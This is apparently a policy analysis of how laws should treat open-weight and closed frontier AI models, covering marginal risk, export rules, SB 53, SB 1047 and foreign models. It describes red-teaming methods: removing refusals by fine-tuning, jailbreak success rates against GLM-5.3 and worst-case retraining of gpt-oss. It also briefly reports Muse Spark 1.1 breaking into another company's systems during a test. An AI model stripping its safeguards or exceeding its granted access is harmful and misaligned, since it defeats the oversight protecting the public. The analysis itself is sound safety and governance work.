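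The word "mainly" also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses a tenth of that on genomes. The biological part comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice Evo 2's total. Yet the model stays below the general threshold of 10^26, and the biological threshold does not apply because most of the data is text. A drafter could close this gap by counting the compute used on biological sequences separately.

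Testing a specialised model is harder than measuring its compute. The direct test, asking the model for a dangerous design and making it in a laboratory, would create the hazard that the law is meant to prevent. Testers can instead measure how well the model predicts known properties of dangerous organisms, or how well it designs harmless ones, and estimate from that how well it could design dangerous ones. Both methods need biologists and secure laboratories more than AI engineers, so a regulator that covers these models will have to hire or borrow experts it would not need for a compute threshold.

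## Does releasing model weights change the risk?

When a test shows that a closed-weight model can do something dangerous, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses the model or shut it down. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded.

### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can also screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as attackers find them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that releasing the weights permanently ends these safeguards, because they all depend on controlling access. The export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models this year could not have shut down an open-weight model, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

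Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard stays in a downloaded copy. But anyone who holds the weights can remove it by training the model further. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had consistently defeated the existing methods within several hundred steps of further training, each step being one small adjustment to the weights. A firm can also remove safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes a model for ordinary work.

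A developer can't take back model weights once it has published them. If it is unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting lets it still choose whether to release the weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai waited briefly with GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks this autumn. It released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

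Hardware still limits who can run the largest open models. CAISI used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and most people would have to rent such chips from a cloud company, which could watch for misuse. This limit won't stop a well-funded attacker, and it holds others back only briefly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

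### What open weights are good for

A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't change or retire the copy it relies on.

Open models can also be much cheaper. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The savings are smaller when the closed model is also cheap. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

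Outside researchers need a model's weights for some safety research, including some of UK AISI's. Access to weights also helps regulators. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on servers it controlled, without going through Z.ai. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* says that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

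Defenders can use open models too, and they keep their copy if a supplier cuts them off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. An October experiment by Epoch AI supports the critic by showing that attackers can exploit a flaw before users install the fix. GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

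Another argument for releasing weights is that if American developers keep theirs closed, people who want an open model will use a Chinese one. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, though relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. It also found that people downloaded the model less than 5% as often in its first month as they did OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in theirs. American developers can evidently attract these users when they release open models.

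### The marginal-risk test

An open model adds risk only if it lets attackers do something they could not already do with everything else available, including search engines, textbooks, closed models and earlier open ones. This added risk, called marginal risk, is the usual basis for judging a release. A model that explains how viruses spread adds almost no risk, because any library has books that explain the same thing.

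The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used this test in a July 2024 report on open weights required by Executive Order 14110. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time, but did not rule out future restrictions either. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

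That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier, and no open model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Now at least one can do much of the work of such an attack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working software exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

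Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in this result. The 64% to 100% range also matters less than it seems, since a determined attacker could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether. The result for Claude matters more to the marginal-risk test, because a regulator can't work out the marginal risk of an open model without knowing how well closed models are protected. If attackers can't get past a closed model's safeguards, an open model with similar abilities adds a great deal to what they can do, but it adds much less if they can get past those safeguards easily.

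The marginal test can also miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous ability. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. The marginal test is also strictest for whoever releases first. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another open model with the same cyber skills would add very little risk, and a regulator that applied only the marginal test would have to allow it.

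### Trying to make an open model dangerous

An attacker can change an open model after downloading it, so counting how often the original refuses harmful requests, as developers used to do, doesn't measure the danger of the version an attacker would use. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable, and then trained it to do better at biology and hacking.

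After the biology training, the model scored substantially higher on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. In OpenAI's own tests, the altered model beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

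After the hacking training, scores on professional-level security puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless it was given hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as managing time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

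OpenAI released the weights after its internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

Although OpenAI was judging its own product, the study is good evidence about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same extra training, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also admit that an attacker with more data or better tools might have got further. The study is much weaker evidence about open models now, because general clumsiness held gpt-oss back, and developers have since worked hard to fix that kind of weakness. Kimi K3, with no extra training, took over an entire simulated company network in one of ten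 attempts.

The government evaluations of 2026 did not repeat OpenAI's approach either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results with the model's built-in safeguards in place, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the task was not framed as an attack. A regulator that wanted worst-case results for foreign open models would have to retrain them itself, which could cost over $1 million per model on OpenAI's assumptions.

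### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Safeguards added after training mostly hide a model's knowledge, so further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues tried leaving the knowledge out from the beginning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text each, some with all the data and some with documents related to biological threats removed. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two words from a list of warning terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. A gentler version used a second model in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

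The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions related to biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as models protected by the best earlier methods could resist.

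The retraining was still modest in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the right text would be harder. They used an existing research dataset that, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably need rarer expertise.

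Filtering also failed when the question came with a passage on the hazardous subject, which the filtered models could use to answer nearly as well as an unfiltered model. A safeguard added after training helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who used both routes. Under the marginal-risk test, this failure is less serious than it sounds, because if an attacker can find the passage with an ordinary search, the model adds only help in understanding it.

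OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to suggest the opposite. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a fact when half the documents containing it are removed, but not when all of them are. Requiring developers to reduce hazardous training data would therefore achieve little, but requiring them to remove it might achieve a good deal.

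O'Brien and colleagues' models were also small. By the usual formula, their training compute was about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, around 200 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b. The tests were multiple-choice questions about facts, and the same filter may not work in a model that can reason its way to something it was never taught. Filtering is also an unpromising defence against hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill, because developers can't remove computer code from the training data and still have a useful model, as they can with papers on dangerous viruses.

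### How many months behind

The most capable models have consistently been closed, and open models reach the same level some months later. Epoch AI, CAISI and UK AISI have all estimated the delay. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, is the most recent estimate. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report names a closed model of similar capability, and the delay shown in the table is the number of months between the two models' release dates.

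| Source and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, general ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
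| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Based on the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which also used tests that are not public, estimated eight months. On one public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96%, close to GPT-5.5's 99%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they can see, so CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth for V4 Pro.

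The estimated gap also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin, which gives a gap of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score gives a gap of six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

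It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but Barry's October figure is at the upper end of that range. The July comparison also used closed models from before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had recorded. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind them. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 software flaws, the leading models produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 produced none.

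Even so, open models can gain an ability within months of closed ones. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a difficult set of simulated attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models solved their first few in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, had done the same by the summer.

### A few months' warning

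The gap means that a dangerous ability seen in a closed model will probably be free to download within a year, and perhaps within four months. Defenders who got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 made strong abilities of the same kind available to everyone about five months later. This gave defenders a useful head start, but many organisations take longer than five months to replace vulnerable systems.

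Open models may match a new ability in a closed model before a yearly revision of the definition can respond to it. Suppose the ability is equally likely to appear in a closed model at any time of year, and the regulator revises its definition every January. If open models trail closed ones by four months, an open model would match the ability before the next revision two times in three. If they trail by eight months, this would happen one time in three. The regulator would do better to decide in advance which abilities matter and act when one first appears in a closed model, rather than wait for an open model to show it.

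Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, falls below both the European and American compute thresholds, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the European threshold and about 6% of the American one. It scored 148 on Epoch's general index of ability, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch speculatively estimates used eleven times as much training compute. Epoch gives no compute figure for most of the newer open models, and some may have used more than Kimi K2.5.

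These estimates cover general ability or cyber, so they are a poor guide to biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. If open models trailed closed ones by the same lag in biology, they would have reached that level by spring 2026. But UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and a developer that filtered its training data well could make the lag in biology much longer.

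### When closed weights are stolen

A developer can also lose control of a closed model through theft or a leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Even a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

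*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways someone might steal weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable attackers would need much more investment over the following years. A closed model's monitoring, account bans and screening run on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the weights gets something very like an open-weight model.

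Theft differs from open release mainly in who ends up with the weights. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself. Far fewer people could then misuse the model, but the thief would be better equipped than most to do so, and would not have to wait months for an open model to catch up. The public would get none of the benefits of open release, and defenders might not know they needed to prepare. Poor security therefore weakens the case for treating closed models as safer. If a foreign government already has a developer's best model, keeping the weights closed still protects against criminals and amateurs, but no longer against that government.

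## Should open and closed models be covered differently?

Lawmakers have four main options for dealing with a developer's loss of control over published weights. They can exempt open-weight models, impose the same duties on developers of open and closed models, set a stricter test for publishing weights, or write separate duties for each kind of release.

### Exempting open models

Companies that make or use open models set out their case in July 2026 in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to aim protections at demonstrated harms. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates a few points of failure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24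 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI and Google have since signed.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customer control, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. This example is hard to answer, because a defender with the same model still has to make and distribute a vaccine. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open ones.

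The worry that restrictions would push users towards Chinese models, also raised in a Just Security article, is a good argument against a ban. It is a much weaker argument against requiring tests, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would exempt any "fully open-source model" from its disclosure rules, however capable the model is. Under those rules, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would require developers to disclose information about their training data and their models' test results, including results on CBRN weapons. The bill includes this exemption even though a model can be covered for having more than 10 million downloads a month, which mostly describes open models.

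The U.S. House of Representatives draft of 19 March does not define that term. If "fully" means that the developer has published the data and code as well as the weights, few leading open models would qualify. The exemption would then make sense for training data, which anyone could already inspect. It would make less sense for CBRN results, because nobody knows how a published model performs until someone tests it. If the FTC decided that open weights were enough, the exemption would cover GLM-5.3, despite its hacking capability.

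The EU AI Act has a narrower exemption. A developer that publishes a model's weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is above that threshold and so is not exempt, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it and could be exempt if its licence qualified.

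A partial exemption is better than an outright one because it spares open developers some paperwork but keeps the safety duties for the most powerful models. However, it relies on the compute threshold to identify those models, so it can miss strong ones, such as Kimi K2.5, that fall below the threshold.

### The White House framework

The testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026 reportedly exempts open models too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the White House meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, and it explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources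 say* reported that officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not face testing either.

The administration has not published its reasons for exempting open models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up trade group against restrictions on Chinese models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wants to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Obsolescence would be a problem for fixed rules on any kind of model, so it does not explain why officials would test only closed ones. The Straits Times reported that other officials have considered restricting open models.

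MacCarthy objects that deciding to publish a model's weights does not make it safer. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Meta was planning to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and under the reported definition that plan could let the successor skip the review.

The exemption is also hard to apply in a review before release. No model is open until its developer has published the weights, so during the 30-day review officials would have to rely on the developer's stated plans. The framework would also need a rule for developers that sell access to a model for a few months and then publish the weights.

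Exempting open models may not help their developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that an exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but that some open developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes a LinkedIn post by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, saying that a closed-only framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Since the programme is voluntary, the government could address open developers' concern by letting them submit models.

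### Tying the threshold to the best open model

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled only closed weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, would normally have approved licences for companies based in 18 countries, including the United States, and refused them for everyone else. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced American chips.

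Published weights needed no licence, and neither did closed models trained with less compute than the largest published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with less would have been exempt. BIS was in effect applying the marginal-risk test by formula, since there is little point in guarding weights weaker than ones anybody can download.

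The weakness was using compute to decide which model was stronger. An open model as capable as Kimi K2.5 would not have moved the threshold if it was trained as efficiently. A large but badly trained open model would have moved it too far and released much better closed models from control. In principle, a foreign developer could have done this on purpose. Comparing capabilities would have avoided the problem, but BIS would have needed test results for both models.

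*The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for published weights as one of three provisions that made the rule largely symbolic. A developer that could not sell its weights to a Chinese company could still have published them for everyone, including that company. BIS said the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh" the risks, which left room to change its mind. That was a fair judgement for early 2025, when BIS believed that no model of any kind yet met the rule's conditions, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

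The rule never took full effect. In May 2025 BIS said that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). Export controls have since affected closed models in another way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that an order led Anthropic to shut down its frontier models in June 2026. The order required a licence only for giving foreign users access, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time.

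### Giving both the same duties

California's SB 53 does not distinguish between open and closed models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. The developer of an open frontier model must therefore publish a report when it releases the model, and a large developer must also have a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights, which sensibly exempts weights that are already public.

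SB 53 can treat open and closed models equally with fairly little difficulty because it mostly requires disclosure, and any developer can write a report. Incident reporting is less even because a company that runs its own service can see how people misuse the model, while the developer of an open model may learn of an attack from the news. A regulator that receives few incident reports about open models should therefore not conclude that they cause few incidents.

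Treating open and closed models equally is harder when the law requires a model to pass a safety test. One objection is that testing open models is pointless because attackers will remove the safeguards. MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make a virus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer would have worked.

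MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. The comparison is weak because fine-tuning a closed model normally goes through the developer, which can refuse the job or close the account. A better reply is that the tester can remove the safeguards too, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests should show whether open models are riskier, so that lawmakers don't have to assume it. The same standard can lead to different decisions for open and closed models. Suppose a developer may release a model only if a determined attacker could not get serious help from it with a biological weapon. A closed model with the relevant knowledge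 might pass because its developer screens requests and bans suspicious users. An open model with the same knowledge would fail because the attacker could turn off the screening.

### Altered copies under SB 1047

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, also used the same wording for open and closed models, but its duties would have been much heavier for open ones. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a covered model *and its derivatives* from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as an attack with mass casualties. Derivatives included exact copies and, up to the bill's limits on fine-tuning, copies that someone else had altered.

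Meta and other open-model developers objected that they could not foresee what strangers would do to a downloaded model. Critics also read early versions of the bill as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy. The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Another amendment replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care that courts already apply in negligence cases.

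The remaining dispute was about who should be responsible when someone alters a model in a predictable way. Opponents wanted to hold the person who altered it responsible, much as the law usually blames the burglar rather than the crowbar's maker. Supporters thought that a developer that knows people will remove its safeguards should take that into account before releasing the model. Supporters have the better argument for alterations that take little time or money, because if someone can make a model dangerous in an afternoon, most of the dangerous ability was there when the developer released it. A firm that spends millions on further training has contributed much more of the ability itself.

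The opponents were right that the bill would have left developers unsure what counted as reasonable care, because a court would have decided that, possibly after a disaster. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by specifying the tests that a developer must run before publishing weights, including an attempt to remove the safeguards. If a developer ran the tests honestly and got an acceptable result, the law could then presume that it had taken reasonable care over copies it does not control.

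### A stricter test for publishing weights

The main reason to demand more before an open release is that the developer cannot correct a mistake afterward. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a danger the tests missed. If the model is closed and the developer would take a month to notice and fix the problem, the expected exposure is 0.1 months. If it is open and defenders would need two years to adapt, the expected exposure is 2.4 months. For the open release to have the same expected exposure as the closed one, the regulator would have to put the chance of danger at about 0.4%.

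That comparison assumes nobody else would have released a similar model. If another developer would have released one six months later anyway, this release adds only six months of exposure, and the acceptable chance of danger rises to about 1.7%. So how much stricter the test should be depends a good deal on how soon other open models will catch up.

Open-model developers would object that a stricter test gives closed companies an advantage and takes useful models away from researchers and small businesses. They have a point if the test applies to every open model. Another article in Just Security suggests choosing how to release each model based on its risk, which would leave most open models unaffected.

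China may be moving towards a stricter test. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Beijing is converging on a system in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. If Beijing adopts this, American lawmakers will have less reason to fear that testing open models at home means losing the market to unregulated Chinese ones. But the Chinese reviewers will be protecting China's interests, and may well approve a model that an American regulator would want to stop.

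### Duties to suit each kind of release

A legislature could ask each developer to take the precautions that work with its kind of release, instead of setting a stricter pass mark for open models. The table shows what this might involve.

| Stage | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test the model with and without safeguards, and test how well they hold | Remove the safeguards, train the model further on dangerous tasks, and test the result |
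| Protecting the weights | As long as the developer keeps them | Until publication |
| Monitoring | Screen requests, ban accounts and report incidents | Follow published research and reports of misuse |
| Response to a new danger | Restrict or withdraw the model | Warn defenders, stop distributing the weights and reconsider the next release |

Existing rules already do part of this. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The code also waives the security commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download. This resembles the 2025 export rule, except that the code compares capability instead of compute. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act can treat publishing the weights as a substantial modification, so a developer that tested its model as a chatbot could not simply reuse that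 assessment for an open release.

The strongest argument for separate duties is that developers can perform all of them. The drawback is the cost of retraining and testing each open model as a capable attacker would. A legislature could require this only for models that first do well on cheaper tests. Open developers would still spend more before release than closed developers, but they would not pay for years of monitoring afterwards.

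Open models that people use through a service also need monitoring. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI, run other developers' open models for paying customers. These hosts can see misuse that the original developer can't. If only developers are covered providers, nobody has a duty to look for it. A legislature could give large hosts some of the monitoring duties of a closed developer, at least for models that the regulator has found dangerous.

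### Partial, restricted and delayed releases

Many releases are neither fully open nor fully closed. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes that some developers share weights under gated licences. Others publish weights with little documentation. Whether a law should treat such a model as open depends on the provision's purpose.

Licence terms matter in deciding which models get an exemption meant to encourage open-source software. The European Commission's guidelines deny the AI Act's open-source exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so even the small versions would not qualify. But licence terms are almost no help to a regulator judging security, because they won't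 deter someone planning a cyberattack. For safety duties, a definition should depend on whether people the developer has not vetted can get the weights.

Gated access falls between open and closed release. A developer that gives weights to 20 laboratories under contract can check who they are and require them to secure their copies. It has much less control if it gives them to thousands of people who fill in a form, as Meta found when someone posted its first LLaMA model online. A regulator could treat a gated release as closed if the developer verifies recipients, keeps their number small and requires adequate security, and as open otherwise.

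Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so delaying release gives everyone time to learn about the model first. The developer offers it as a service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a bargain along these lines. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. In return, they would have to release capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

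A regulator should base the delay before a model's weights are published on how quickly other open models are progressing. If these reach the same level of cyber ability in about six months, a three-month delay gives defenders a head start, while a two-year delay would mostly hold back a model that attackers no longer needed. A delay helps less with biological risks, since defences can take years to build. The law should also treat publishing the weights as a new event that needs its own review, even if the model was reviewed when it was closed.

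### Foreign weights that are already online

The hardest cases for an American regulator are open models from companies that have no office, staff or assets in the United States. A fine has little effect on such a company, and the regulator can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Some of these models, such as DeepSeek-V3, also fall below the compute threshold in SB 53, so the law would not cover them even if their developers were in California.

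American companies use open-weight models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by House Republicans and the House committee on China. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures also exclude companies that run the models on their own computers. The report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5.

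A ban on business use would therefore hurt many ordinary companies, and Amodei argues that it would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. MacCarthy would instead let models that pass a safety assessment onto the American market, wherever they come from, and ban those that fail. The government would enforce the ban through American cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face.

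MacCarthy compares critics of this idea to opponents of gun control, who say that only outlaws would keep their guns. He is right that a law can be useful even if some people evade it. Removing a model from the main sites would stop casual users, and a rule for cloud companies would hinder anyone who needs to rent chips to run the largest models. But weights are easier to copy than guns. People could still share the files directly, run smaller models at home or rent computers abroad. Enforcement through American companies would reduce misuse by amateurs much more than misuse by foreign governments or well-organised criminals.

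Barring hosts from offering a model would work best soon after its release, before many people have copies. The regulator would have to download and test important foreign models within days, as CAISI can do without the developer's help, and tell hosts promptly which ones they may not offer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Hugging Face has more than 200,000 text-generation models, so the regulator would have to choose a few and expect hosts to watch for renamed or slightly altered copies.

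If a legislature defines a covered system as whatever a covered provider makes, the regulator can do nothing about a dangerous model whose developer is out of reach. The legislature should therefore let the regulator designate the model itself and place duties on American companies that host or sell it. The EU partly solves this problem for developers that want to do business there by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, unless their model qualifies for the open-source exemption and does not pose systemic risk.

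American and Chinese regulators could reach each other's developers only by cooperating. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to meet its safety rules before entering the American market. Amodei believes limited cooperation with China against biological weapons may be possible, since an epidemic would threaten both countries. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder measure, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill could persuade companies to switch if the American models were good and cheap enough, but it would not stop anyone who wanted a dangerous model from getting it.

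## How have lawmakers arranged for the definition to be revised?

Most lawmakers who put a threshold into a frontier AI law expected it to go out of date and assigned someone to review it. They disagree about how often that review should happen and how much the reviewer can change.

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with four colleagues from both parties on 19 December 2024. The bill, whose official text is U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal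 oversight into frontier AI* reports that every developer whose systems pass a compute threshold would have to take part.

| Law or bill | Who revises | How often | Main criteria | Direction | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | State agency, with a board's approval | Yearly from January 2027 | Technical developments, accepted standards, risk of critical harm | Either | Yes |
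| SB 53 (California, in force) | State department advises the legislature | Yearly from January 2027 | Who is at the frontier, simplicity, early notice, outside checking | Either | No |
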